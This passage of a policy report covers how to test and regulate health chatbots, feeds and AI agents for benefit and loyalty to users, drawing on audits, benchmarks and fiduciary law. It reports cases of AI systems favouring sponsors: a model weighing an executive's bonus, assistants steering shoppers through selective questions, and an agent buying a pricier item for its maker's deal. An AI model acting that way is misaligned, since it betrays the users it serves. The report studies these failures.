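Step counts can't show whether the 58-year-old is glad she took the extra walks. A provider could ask her a specific question at the weekend, such as whether she would want another reminder like Tuesday's. A video company could list what she watched on Thursday night and ask which items she would choose again. Her answers would reflect her considered preferences better than a rating she taps at 11 p.m.

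Users' answers are more informative when compared with those of people who don't use the system. A recommended feed doesn't appear to be helping if 70% of the people who have it are content with how they spent their evenings, compared with 80% of the people without it. The provider should also ask people what they want before they start using the system. Otherwise it will count people who came to love conspiracy theories through the feed as satisfied, even if they wouldn't have wanted that at the start.

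The wording of the questions needs a separate test. The provider could ask half the users whether the reminders helped and the other half whether they intruded. If most people in both groups say yes, users probably have no settled view for the provider to cite.

Low response rates can make a survey nearly useless. In the Chinese hospital trial, 13% of patients replied. Suppose 130 of 1,000 users reply and 104 of them, or 80%, endorse the prompts. The true share is 10% if none of the other 870 endorse the prompts, and 97% if all of them do. The provider could narrow that range by paying a smaller random sample to answer and following up with people who have stopped using the app.

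Users' sincere approval of a system doesn't prove that it benefits them. In VALENTINE, 93 patients gave the system an average of 78 out of 100 for ease of use, but it had no detectable effect on their walking after six months.

### Did someone else's money change the advice?

A paired test can show whether a commercial incentive changes a system's recommendations. The tester sends the same case to the same system once with the incentive and once without it, and repeats this many times. If the answers systematically differ, the incentive must be the reason, because nothing else changed. Users' health outcomes can't replace this test. If a chatbot recommends an advertiser's blood pressure drug to 1,000 people and they all do well, their health records still can't show whether it would have recommended a cheaper drug if nobody had paid.

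The drug advertising experiment at Mount Sinai worked this way. The method comes close to a direct test of loyalty to the user.

However, an advertisement adds claims about a drug as well as a sponsor, and a model might respond to the claims alone. A third version of each case, with the same claims from a source that has nothing to sell, would help testers separate the effect of the claims from the effect of the sponsor.

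*Loyalty Capture* (2026) varies who benefits from a model's decisions in a business setting. In one example, a model considering whether to cancel a research project calculates in its written reasoning that the $75,000 saving would lift profits past a target and earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. Changing the beneficiary makes it possible to separate a response to the bonus from ordinary caution about spending. The researchers stress that this doesn't reveal intent, even when the model's written reasoning mentions the money. That hardly matters to a user, since advice influenced by someone else's financial gain is bad for her whether or not the model has anything like a motive.

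A paired test can miss influence that is present in both versions. If a model has learned to prefer familiar drug brands, as in the study Wanjek describes, removing the advertisement won't remove the preference. The test can also miss the influence of web pages the chatbot relies on, which private providers can have without paying the chatbot company. According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, and the answers directed users to potentially misleading material from private providers.

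It can also miss steering that happens before the recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines shopping assistants that favour a product through the questions they ask. An assistant helping the 58-year-old buy a blood pressure monitor might ask about battery life, where the sponsor's product is best, and never ask what size of cuff she needs. Its recommendation would still follow from her answers. In simulations, a mild commercial instruction did not cause this steering, but an explicit order to steer through questions did. Testers therefore need to run whole conversations, with a simulated user who answers only what the assistant asks.

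Small errors in the set-up also matter. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight-booking experiments, they ran into three programming failures that produced no error message and that the original paper's description wouldn't have prevented. Anyone publishing a paired test should include the code and the raw answers.

### What do health benchmarks score?

Benchmarks allow quick comparison by giving many models the same cases and scoring their answers. NOHARM, from researchers at Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco, uses 100 clinical cases and a standard that 29 physicians set to measure how often a model's advice could cause severe harm. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports rates of potentially severe harm from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick.

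Earlier results ranged from 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 40.1 for GPT-4o mini, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. The best models have probably improved, but with only 100 cases, a measured rate of 9% is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%.

Klaus and MacCarthy call the results a serious threat to public health. The results are worrying, but they come from cases chosen for a test and describe what could happen if someone followed the advice. They should also be compared with how doctors perform. PPC Land reports that AI systems did better on safety than ten internal medicine specialists who worked through some of the same cases. A patient choosing between a chatbot and a doctor needs to know both error rates. If the patient's only alternative is no advice, the chatbot should be compared with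 that instead.

Other benchmarks rate how good advice looks. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), advice based on simulated changes to a person's wearable data beat generic advice in 2,570 of 2,613 comparisons. It scored 4.94 out of 5 for "predicted health impact", against 4.17 for the generic advice. These ratings judge only the text, so they don't show whether anyone would follow the advice or get healthier.

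Chatbots' high scores on medical exams may not carry over to ordinary users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), an experiment by Bean and colleagues, randomly assigned 1,298 people to use either one of three chatbots or a source of their own choice. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) summarises the finding as a lack of evidence that chatbots help the public make better decisions, despite near-perfect exam scores. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old, so the result may not hold for current ones, which need the same test with real people.

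Neither NOHARM's harm score nor the coaching score measures whether an advertiser's payment changes a system's advice, or how the advice affects a user over six months. Researchers could easily fill the first gap by running NOHARM's 100 cases with and without a sponsor and publishing both harm rates for each model. Fixed cases can't measure effects over time, so researchers would have to follow real users.

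### What can outsiders get at?

Anyone who can pay the fees can send questions to most leading models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Flathers and colleagues used APIs for their mental health study, but only five of the 41 models offered a fixed, dated version, and the developers could update some of the others without notice. The team therefore recorded the model name returned with each answer, and it plans to publish all the answers so that others can later see how the models' behaviour has changed.

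API access lets an auditor test the model but not the whole product. Flathers and colleagues sent each question with no instructions from a provider, whereas the 58-year-old's chatbot has such instructions, along with her medical records and whatever it has stored about her. An auditor who finds nothing wrong through the API may have tested a system quite different from the one she uses.

Volunteers can fill part of that gap by sharing what appears on their screens, as they did in the studies of Twitter and YouTube. Their data show what a system recommended, but usually not which other options it evaluated or what it was optimising for. Outsiders seldom get internal data like those that exposed the bias in the hospital software.

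To check the watch's reminders properly, an auditor would need a log of every decision, including the times the watch sent nothing, with the probability of a reminder each time. She would also need to know what reward the system optimizes and see the results for people who got no reminders. To test a chatbot for commercial influence, she would need to switch the commercial incentive on and off in the live product. A provider could allow both checks without publishing anyone's records by letting an independent team work inside its systems, as long as the team followed a plan published in advance and was free to publish unfavorable results.

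The table sets out what each test can find, assuming that whoever runs it has the access it needs.

| Test | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on past records | Choices that look worse than current practice | Hidden differences between patients, a badly chosen goal, people's reactions to the software |
| Micro-randomised trial | Prompts that do nothing, or that stop working | Walking less later in the day, no benefit to health, regret |
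| Long-running group without suggestions | Gains that vanish, slow harm | Small effects if the groups are small, harm to a minority |
| Results by subgroup | Groups that lose while the average gains | Differences too small for the sample, groups nobody thought to check |
| Later endorsement survey | Regret, unwanted interruptions | Harm users can't see, wants the system itself has changed, the views of people who don't reply |
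| Paired incentive test | Advice that shifts when someone pays | Bias present in both versions, steering through questions if the test covers only the final answer |
| Health benchmark | Dangerous or incomplete answers to set cases | Payers' influence, users' misunderstandings, effects over time |
| Outside audit through an API | Patterns across many answers and models | The provider's instructions, users' records and memories, unannounced updates |

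## Should the law require these systems to be loyal to users?

A narrow legal duty of loyalty probably makes sense for assistants that give people personal health advice or act for them. Existing American and European law deals mostly with unsafe products, deception and serious harm, so a provider that has made no promises can often let its own income influence advice that looks sound. The case for extending the duty to feeds and insurers is weaker.

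### Why a doctor owes more than a shopkeeper

American law generally treats a doctor as a *fiduciary*, someone who has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. A shop assistant, by contrast, can praise the most expensive running shoes without mentioning the commission. The 58-year-old knows the assistant is selling, and she can try the shoes on or go to another shop, but she can't judge her doctor's advice that way.

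Balkin (2014) explains in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* that a fiduciary's client hands over something valuable, such as money or confidential information. The fiduciary must look after it carefully, avoid conflicts of interest and never use it against the client. Businesses dealing at arm's length mostly owe customers only what they agreed to in a contract, which the businesses often write themselves.

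Even for doctors, a general duty of loyalty isn't enough. Many American doctors earn more when they provide more services, so Congress has added specific bans. For example, it bars doctors from referring Medicare patients for certain tests to a laboratory in which the doctor has a financial stake.

### From data to advice

Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating some online companies as *information fiduciaries*, because people have to trust them with sensitive information. Such a company could not use a user's data against her, even if it had never promised not to. The duties would vary with the service, so Facebook would owe its users fewer duties than a psychotherapist owes patients.

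barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries* (2020) reproduces the abstract of a later essay in which Balkin argues that the duties should "run with the data". If a chatbot company passed the 58-year-old's heart rate to another firm, that firm would owe her the same confidentiality, care and loyalty. Balkin would also require companies to let regulators inspect their algorithms. More than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill along these lines, the Data Care Act, in December 2018, but Congress has not passed it.

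Balkin's proposal starts from what companies do with data, whereas Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, start from what the software recommends. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones obvious, and puts the user's interests first. They suggest that the provider's income should depend on whether people use the assistant, but not on what it does for them. A monthly subscription would meet this condition, but a commission on drugs would not. A fee per conversation would seem to meet it too, although it would reward the provider for keeping the user talking.

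They say a loyal system would ideally learn its user's values from her choices, or "revealed preferences". But such a system would again recommend stroke videos at 11 p.m. to a user who watches them.

### When does an assistant's maker become a fiduciary?

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues more specifically that the duty arises from developers' continuing discretion over matters central to users' welfare, together with users' vulnerability and reliance. Users are vulnerable because they can't see how developers train, test or revise the system. They also come to rely on developers as they share more of their history and adjust the assistant to suit themselves.

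Lange argues that a fiduciary duty depends on an *undertaking*, a commitment to act in another person's interest, on which that person then reasonably relies. Discretion over someone isn't enough, since employers have it over their staff without being fiduciaries. A developer can make an undertaking without stating it, by building an assistant that seems attentive to users and encourages them to depend on it. Contract terms that deny the commitment don't necessarily cancel it.

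A chatbot that has read the 58-year-old's records and advised her for months would easily qualify. Her video feed probably wouldn't, because Lange limits the argument to assistants that people use over long periods and excludes digital platforms in general. Lange also describes what developers owe users and how they should organise themselves, so the paper doesn't show that the 58-year-old could win damages today.

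The account has four duties, and a health assistant could breach each of them in a different way.

Under a duty of loyalty, the developer must not put its own interests, or a third party's, before the user's. Suppose the team that decides how many health updates to send a user earns bonuses when users return more often. On Lange's account, this conflict is already a breach, even if every update so far has been useful. Similarly, a trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the client was entitled to a decision that the trustee's own profit did not influence.

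The developer must eliminate the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, for example by giving the decision to people who gain nothing when users return and letting outsiders review their reasons. If neither works, it must stop the conflicted activity. Lange thinks neutralising is harder for AI than for a financial adviser, because the adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice, while a developer may train its assistant to increase engagement.

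Care includes a duty to find things out. If a company's data show that users with rising blood pressure often take ibuprofen, its assistant should ask such users whether they take it. The company should also look for harm that builds up too slowly for users to notice, such as a growing habit of asking about the same symptom every hour. Lange argues that a developer who could detect such a pattern but doesn't look for it breaches this duty, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. A company may limit what it collects to protect privacy, but not to avoid learning what it has a duty to know. It would be difficult to tell these motives apart, which is partly why Lange wants companies to document their reasons.

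Candour requires the company to tell users about important changes before they happen, such as a new rule on whether their conversations train its models. Candour also requires the assistant to stop flattering users, because a warning at sign-up that it tends to flatter people won't help them much six months later.

Good faith limits the grounds on which a developer can change the assistant. Suppose the 58-year-old has asked for blunt daily figures, but the company decides that people like her worry too much and announces that the assistant will give only weekly summaries. It expects to lose money on the change. Lange would still see a breach if the company imposed its own view of what is good for her, even a correct one. The company should justify the change more carefully than usual and, where possible, let her keep the old setting. It can still make changes to comply with the law, prevent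 abuse or protect other people.

This is the most debatable of the four duties. It protects the user from a paternalistic company, but it could also delay useful corrections. On Lange's account, a developer could remove flattery that users have come to enjoy, because flattery breaches candour. It is less clear what the developer could do about truthful daily figures that make many users anxious. Making any change optional would respect users' wishes but might not help those who most need it.

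### Advisers that seem human, and agents that act

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that a company that designs a chatbot to talk like a trusted adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities, including loyalty. One objection is that a chatbot is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a tool such as a hammer. Erickson replies that a hammer doesn't offer guidance on every part of someone's life, and that the company can owe the duty even if the chatbot is only a tool.

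Erickson's design would require an assistant with a conflict of interest to disclose it, remove it or decline to answer. The assistant would disclose anything that would lead a reasonable person to consider it compromised. Users would keep their freedom, so they could still get information about vaping, along with a warning. Disclosure is the weak part of the design, because it did little to protect people in the experiments on sponsored books and coin jars.

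Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, draw on the law governing people who act for others to discuss software agents that buy things. If someone gives a human agent $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent can't keep the difference. Suppose a user asks a software agent for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds one at $425 and another at $450, and picks the $450 one because the agent's maker has a deal with the seller. The user gets what she asked for within her budget and never learns that she has lost $25. By the usual standards for AI models, the software was helpful and did no apparent harm, so Riedl and Desai want developers to train for loyalty as well.

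AI models may fail to be loyal to users partly because of the order in which they prioritize instructions. OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 ranked the platform's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. Some ranking of this kind is useful because it stops users from overriding safety limits. But it also lets a company's secret preference for a seller override the user's request for the best price.

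Riedl and Desai think companies might adopt loyalty voluntarily to improve their position in court. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) think loyalty will require a statute or regulation. Courts treat software as an instrument of its user, and are unlikely to call the developer the user's agent when the user doesn't directly control what the developer does.

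One proposal is a legal duty of loyalty to users for developers and for companies that offer agents to the public, starting with fields such as healthcare and finance. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent, and could not steer users towards partners in ways that materially harm users' interests. They would need informed consent to use a user's data for anything beyond the task, and the user's approval before an agent takes certain high-stakes actions.

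The duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated to it. It would cover an agent that the 58-year-old asked to buy her a blood pressure monitor, but it might not cover a chatbot that only told her which one to buy, although a recommendation can cost her just as much. A health version of the law should cover personal advice as well as purchases.

### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

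The best-known critics of information fiduciaries are Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they accept that online platforms do harm that calls for legal intervention, but doubt that treating platforms as fiduciaries is the right kind.

Khan and Pozen's first objection, summarised in *Symposium*, is that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for its shareholders. Facebook has little reason to put users first as long as advertisers are its only paying customers.

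Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, a director who deliberately ignored it to make more money could be personally liable under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Financial firms already owe duties to clients while having shareholders. Tuch seems right that duties to shareholders and users are legally compatible, but companies would still have an incentive to interpret the duty to users as narrowly as possible.

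Courts may also interpret a duty of loyalty narrowly. Genasci Smith and colleagues' model is a 1974 American law that makes the people who run employee benefit plans fiduciaries. In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), the doctors in a patient's health plan owned it and shared its profits. Her doctor had her wait eight days for a scan at one of the plan's own facilities, and her appendix ruptured. She won a malpractice claim, but the Supreme Court held that such mixed decisions about treatment and coverage were not fiduciary acts under the 1974 law. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nearly every for-profit plan of this kind would be open to challenge. A legislature that wants a duty of loyalty to change how companies make money will have to write that explicitly into the law.

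Khan and Pozen also argue that Facebook isn't much like a doctor, because it provides access to a network rather than expert judgments about individuals, and doesn't need most of the data it collects to do its job. This is a good objection to calling the owner of a feed a fiduciary, but a poor one in the case of a health assistant, which does give individual advice and gives better advice when it has the user's records.

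They also worry that the fiduciary label could distract lawmakers from the companies' market power and advertising business. Balkin and Lange both say other reforms are still needed, and Lange warns that companies might adopt the recommended procedures without resolving the conflict.

### What would loyalty require?

The duty may also be too vague to enforce. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) asks whether loyalty should mean obeying people or acting in their best interests. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* similarly asks whether a loyal agent need only avoid harm. At 11 p.m., a feed designed to obey her would play the stroke video, while one designed to protect her health would suggest sleep. A judge would struggle to say which is loyal. Tuch, who defends the duty, accepts that its advocates need to be more specific.

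Supporters can reply that lawmakers needn't adopt all of fiduciary law. A post on the privacy site TeachPrivacy argues that Khan and Pozen took the idea too literally, and that fiduciary law can supply concepts for writing privacy rules.

A good first step, suggested by Aguirre and colleagues, is to separate clear disloyalty from cases where the user's interests are hard to specify. A judge doesn't need to know which of four blood pressure drugs is best for the 58-year-old to see that a commission influenced the choice. Lawmakers could ban income that depends on what an assistant recommends, and leave harder questions about her interests to her and her doctor.

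### Would liability make advice more defensive?

In the Sichuan hospital trial, Chen and colleagues attributed the chatbot's tendency to recommend tests over medicines to developers' fear of lawsuits. More liability could make this worse. Suppose a symptom has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a disease that a test would catch, and catching it would be worth $20,000 to the patient. The test is then worth $20 to her on average, so if it costs her $50, she would do better to skip it. But a provider that had to pay $20,000 for each missed case would expect to lose $20 by not recommending the test and nothing by recommending it, so it would recommend the test to everyone with the symptom.

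A duty of loyalty needn't have this effect, because a breach depends on why the provider gave the advice, not on the outcome. Recommending a needless test to avoid a lawsuit would itself put the company's interests before the patient's. But the motive is hard to prove, since defensive caution and honest caution can lead to the same advice. Doctors order defensive tests even though they owe their patients loyalty. A law could reduce the pressure to give defensive advice by protecting a provider from some claims over honest mistakes if independent testers had found its advice reasonably accurate and free of commercial influence.

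### What existing rules reach

The table shows which of the three tests of a suggestion each rule mainly addresses: benefit to the user, loyalty to her, or refusal (whether she can see the influence and turn it down).

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Main test it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful AI manipulation | Applies since February 2025 | Refusal, and benefit where the harm is serious |
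| EU duties on recommended feeds | Apply, with extra duties for the largest platforms | Refusal |
| Medical-device law | Applies in the US and EU if the intended use is medical | Benefit |
| California's AB 489 | Applies since January 2026 | Refusal, by showing her that no licensed professional is involved |
| US consumer-protection law | Applies | Refusal, and loyalty where a company has promised it |
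| Duty of loyalty for AI agents | Proposed | Loyalty |

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine for manipulation is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is the same maximum that Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives for a newer ban in the same article of the Act.

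These conditions would cover an assistant that frightened someone into stopping her heart medicine. A duty of loyalty is meant to also cover an assistant that steered her toward one of two suitable drugs to earn a commission, which these conditions would probably miss because she would suffer no significant harm.

For feeds, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and forbids designs that deceive or manipulate users. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer a version of each feed that isn't based on profiling. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to public health and users' mental well-being. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop Facebook and Instagram from switching people back to the profiled feed after they had turned it off. Turning it off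 helps the 58-year-old only if it is still off at 11 p.m. Even then, she gets a feed that ignores her tastes rather than one built around what she would choose on reflection.

Whether medical-device law applies to a product depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. In the United States, software meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is generally a device, while software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not. EU law distinguishes medical purposes from well-being in a similar way. The watch's reminder to stand up therefore falls outside both laws, but its alert for possible high blood pressure is a medical device. OpenAI's statement that its health product isn't for diagnosis or treatment helps the product count as a wellness product, although regulators can also consider how a company markets a product.

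The line between medical devices and wellness products can move. In July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration warned WHOOP that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised device. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance to let some wearables estimate blood pressure as wellness products. In Europe, amendments to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They postponed the act's requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Device rules would in any case do little to ensure loyalty, because an accurate blood pressure alert could still send a user to a clinic that pays the device's maker.

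California's AB 489, signed in October 2025, forbids AI companies from using words or design features that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care. Chen and colleagues note that state licensing boards can investigate and penalise violations. The law could stop a chatbot from calling itself "Doctor", but the company could drop the title and keep the same advice and sponsors. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, but this doesn't require a company to change its advice or sponsors either.

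American consumer-protection law comes closest to enforcing loyalty, because the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. If OpenAI broke its promise that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers, the agency could treat the promise as deceptive. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to pursue. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the FTC's 2024 cases against AI companies concerned marketing claims, not hidden incentives. DoNotPay, for example, had exaggerated what its "AI lawyer" could do. The agency could argue that secretly steering users is unfair, but it would generally have to show substantial injury that users couldn't reasonably avoid.

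Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect.

### Bans, licences, liability or audits?

A ban on advertising beside health advice would be the simplest remedy. Inspectors could check compliance by looking at the screen, without having to define the user's best interests. OpenAI already says it keeps advertisements away from health topics, so a ban would cost it little and would prevent it from reversing that policy. The change would be larger in the United States than in the EU, which bans advertising prescription drugs to the public. Such advertising is legal in the United States, and the Constitution protects commercial speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down, on free-speech grounds, a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. A ban would also need a rule for borderline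 questions, such as which shoes suit a sore knee, and it wouldn't stop undisclosed commissions.

Licensing could keep incompetent products off the market, as it keeps incompetent doctors from practicing. But a doctor's knowledge changes slowly, while a company can replace a model overnight, so the regulator would have to retest the product after each major update. Large companies could afford this retesting more easily than small ones. A lighter requirement is registration, as in Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, published as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would require providers of AI agents to register with the FTC and would forbid the agents to benefit their providers in ways that harm users. In August it was still a draft, and its future was uncertain.

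Product liability works best when someone suffers a serious, visible injury. A new EU directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where the company won't disclose evidence. The directive covers injury, including recognised psychological harm, but not the extra $12 someone spends on a sponsored drug. If a million users each lose $12, they lose $12 million in total, but hardly any would notice and none would find it worthwhile to sue alone. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude for similar reasons that private lawsuits can't enforce loyalty by themselves.

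Mandatory audits can find those small losses, because testers can compare thousands of answers with and without a sponsor. The Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms. But the platforms choose and pay the auditors, who may want to be hired again. For health assistants, a regulator could assign the auditor and charge the company. Audits also need a rule to enforce, because finding that a commission changes one recommendation in eight achieves little if commissions are legal.

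The best combination for health assistants is probably a ban on advertising and commissions tied to health advice, with audits to enforce it and product liability for serious injuries. Lawmakers could add a general duty of loyalty to catch arrangements they didn't foresee, such as a sponsor paying for training data instead of advertisements. Licensing makes more sense for software that prescribes drugs than for software that explains test results.

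Insurers need different rules. An insurer that paid for whatever each patient wanted would raise everyone else's premiums, so it can't be loyal to one member in the way a doctor can. The law could still require it to base each decision on the member's own condition and to give reasons she can challenge. Since very few people appeal denials, a regulator could also have independent doctors review a random sample of them.
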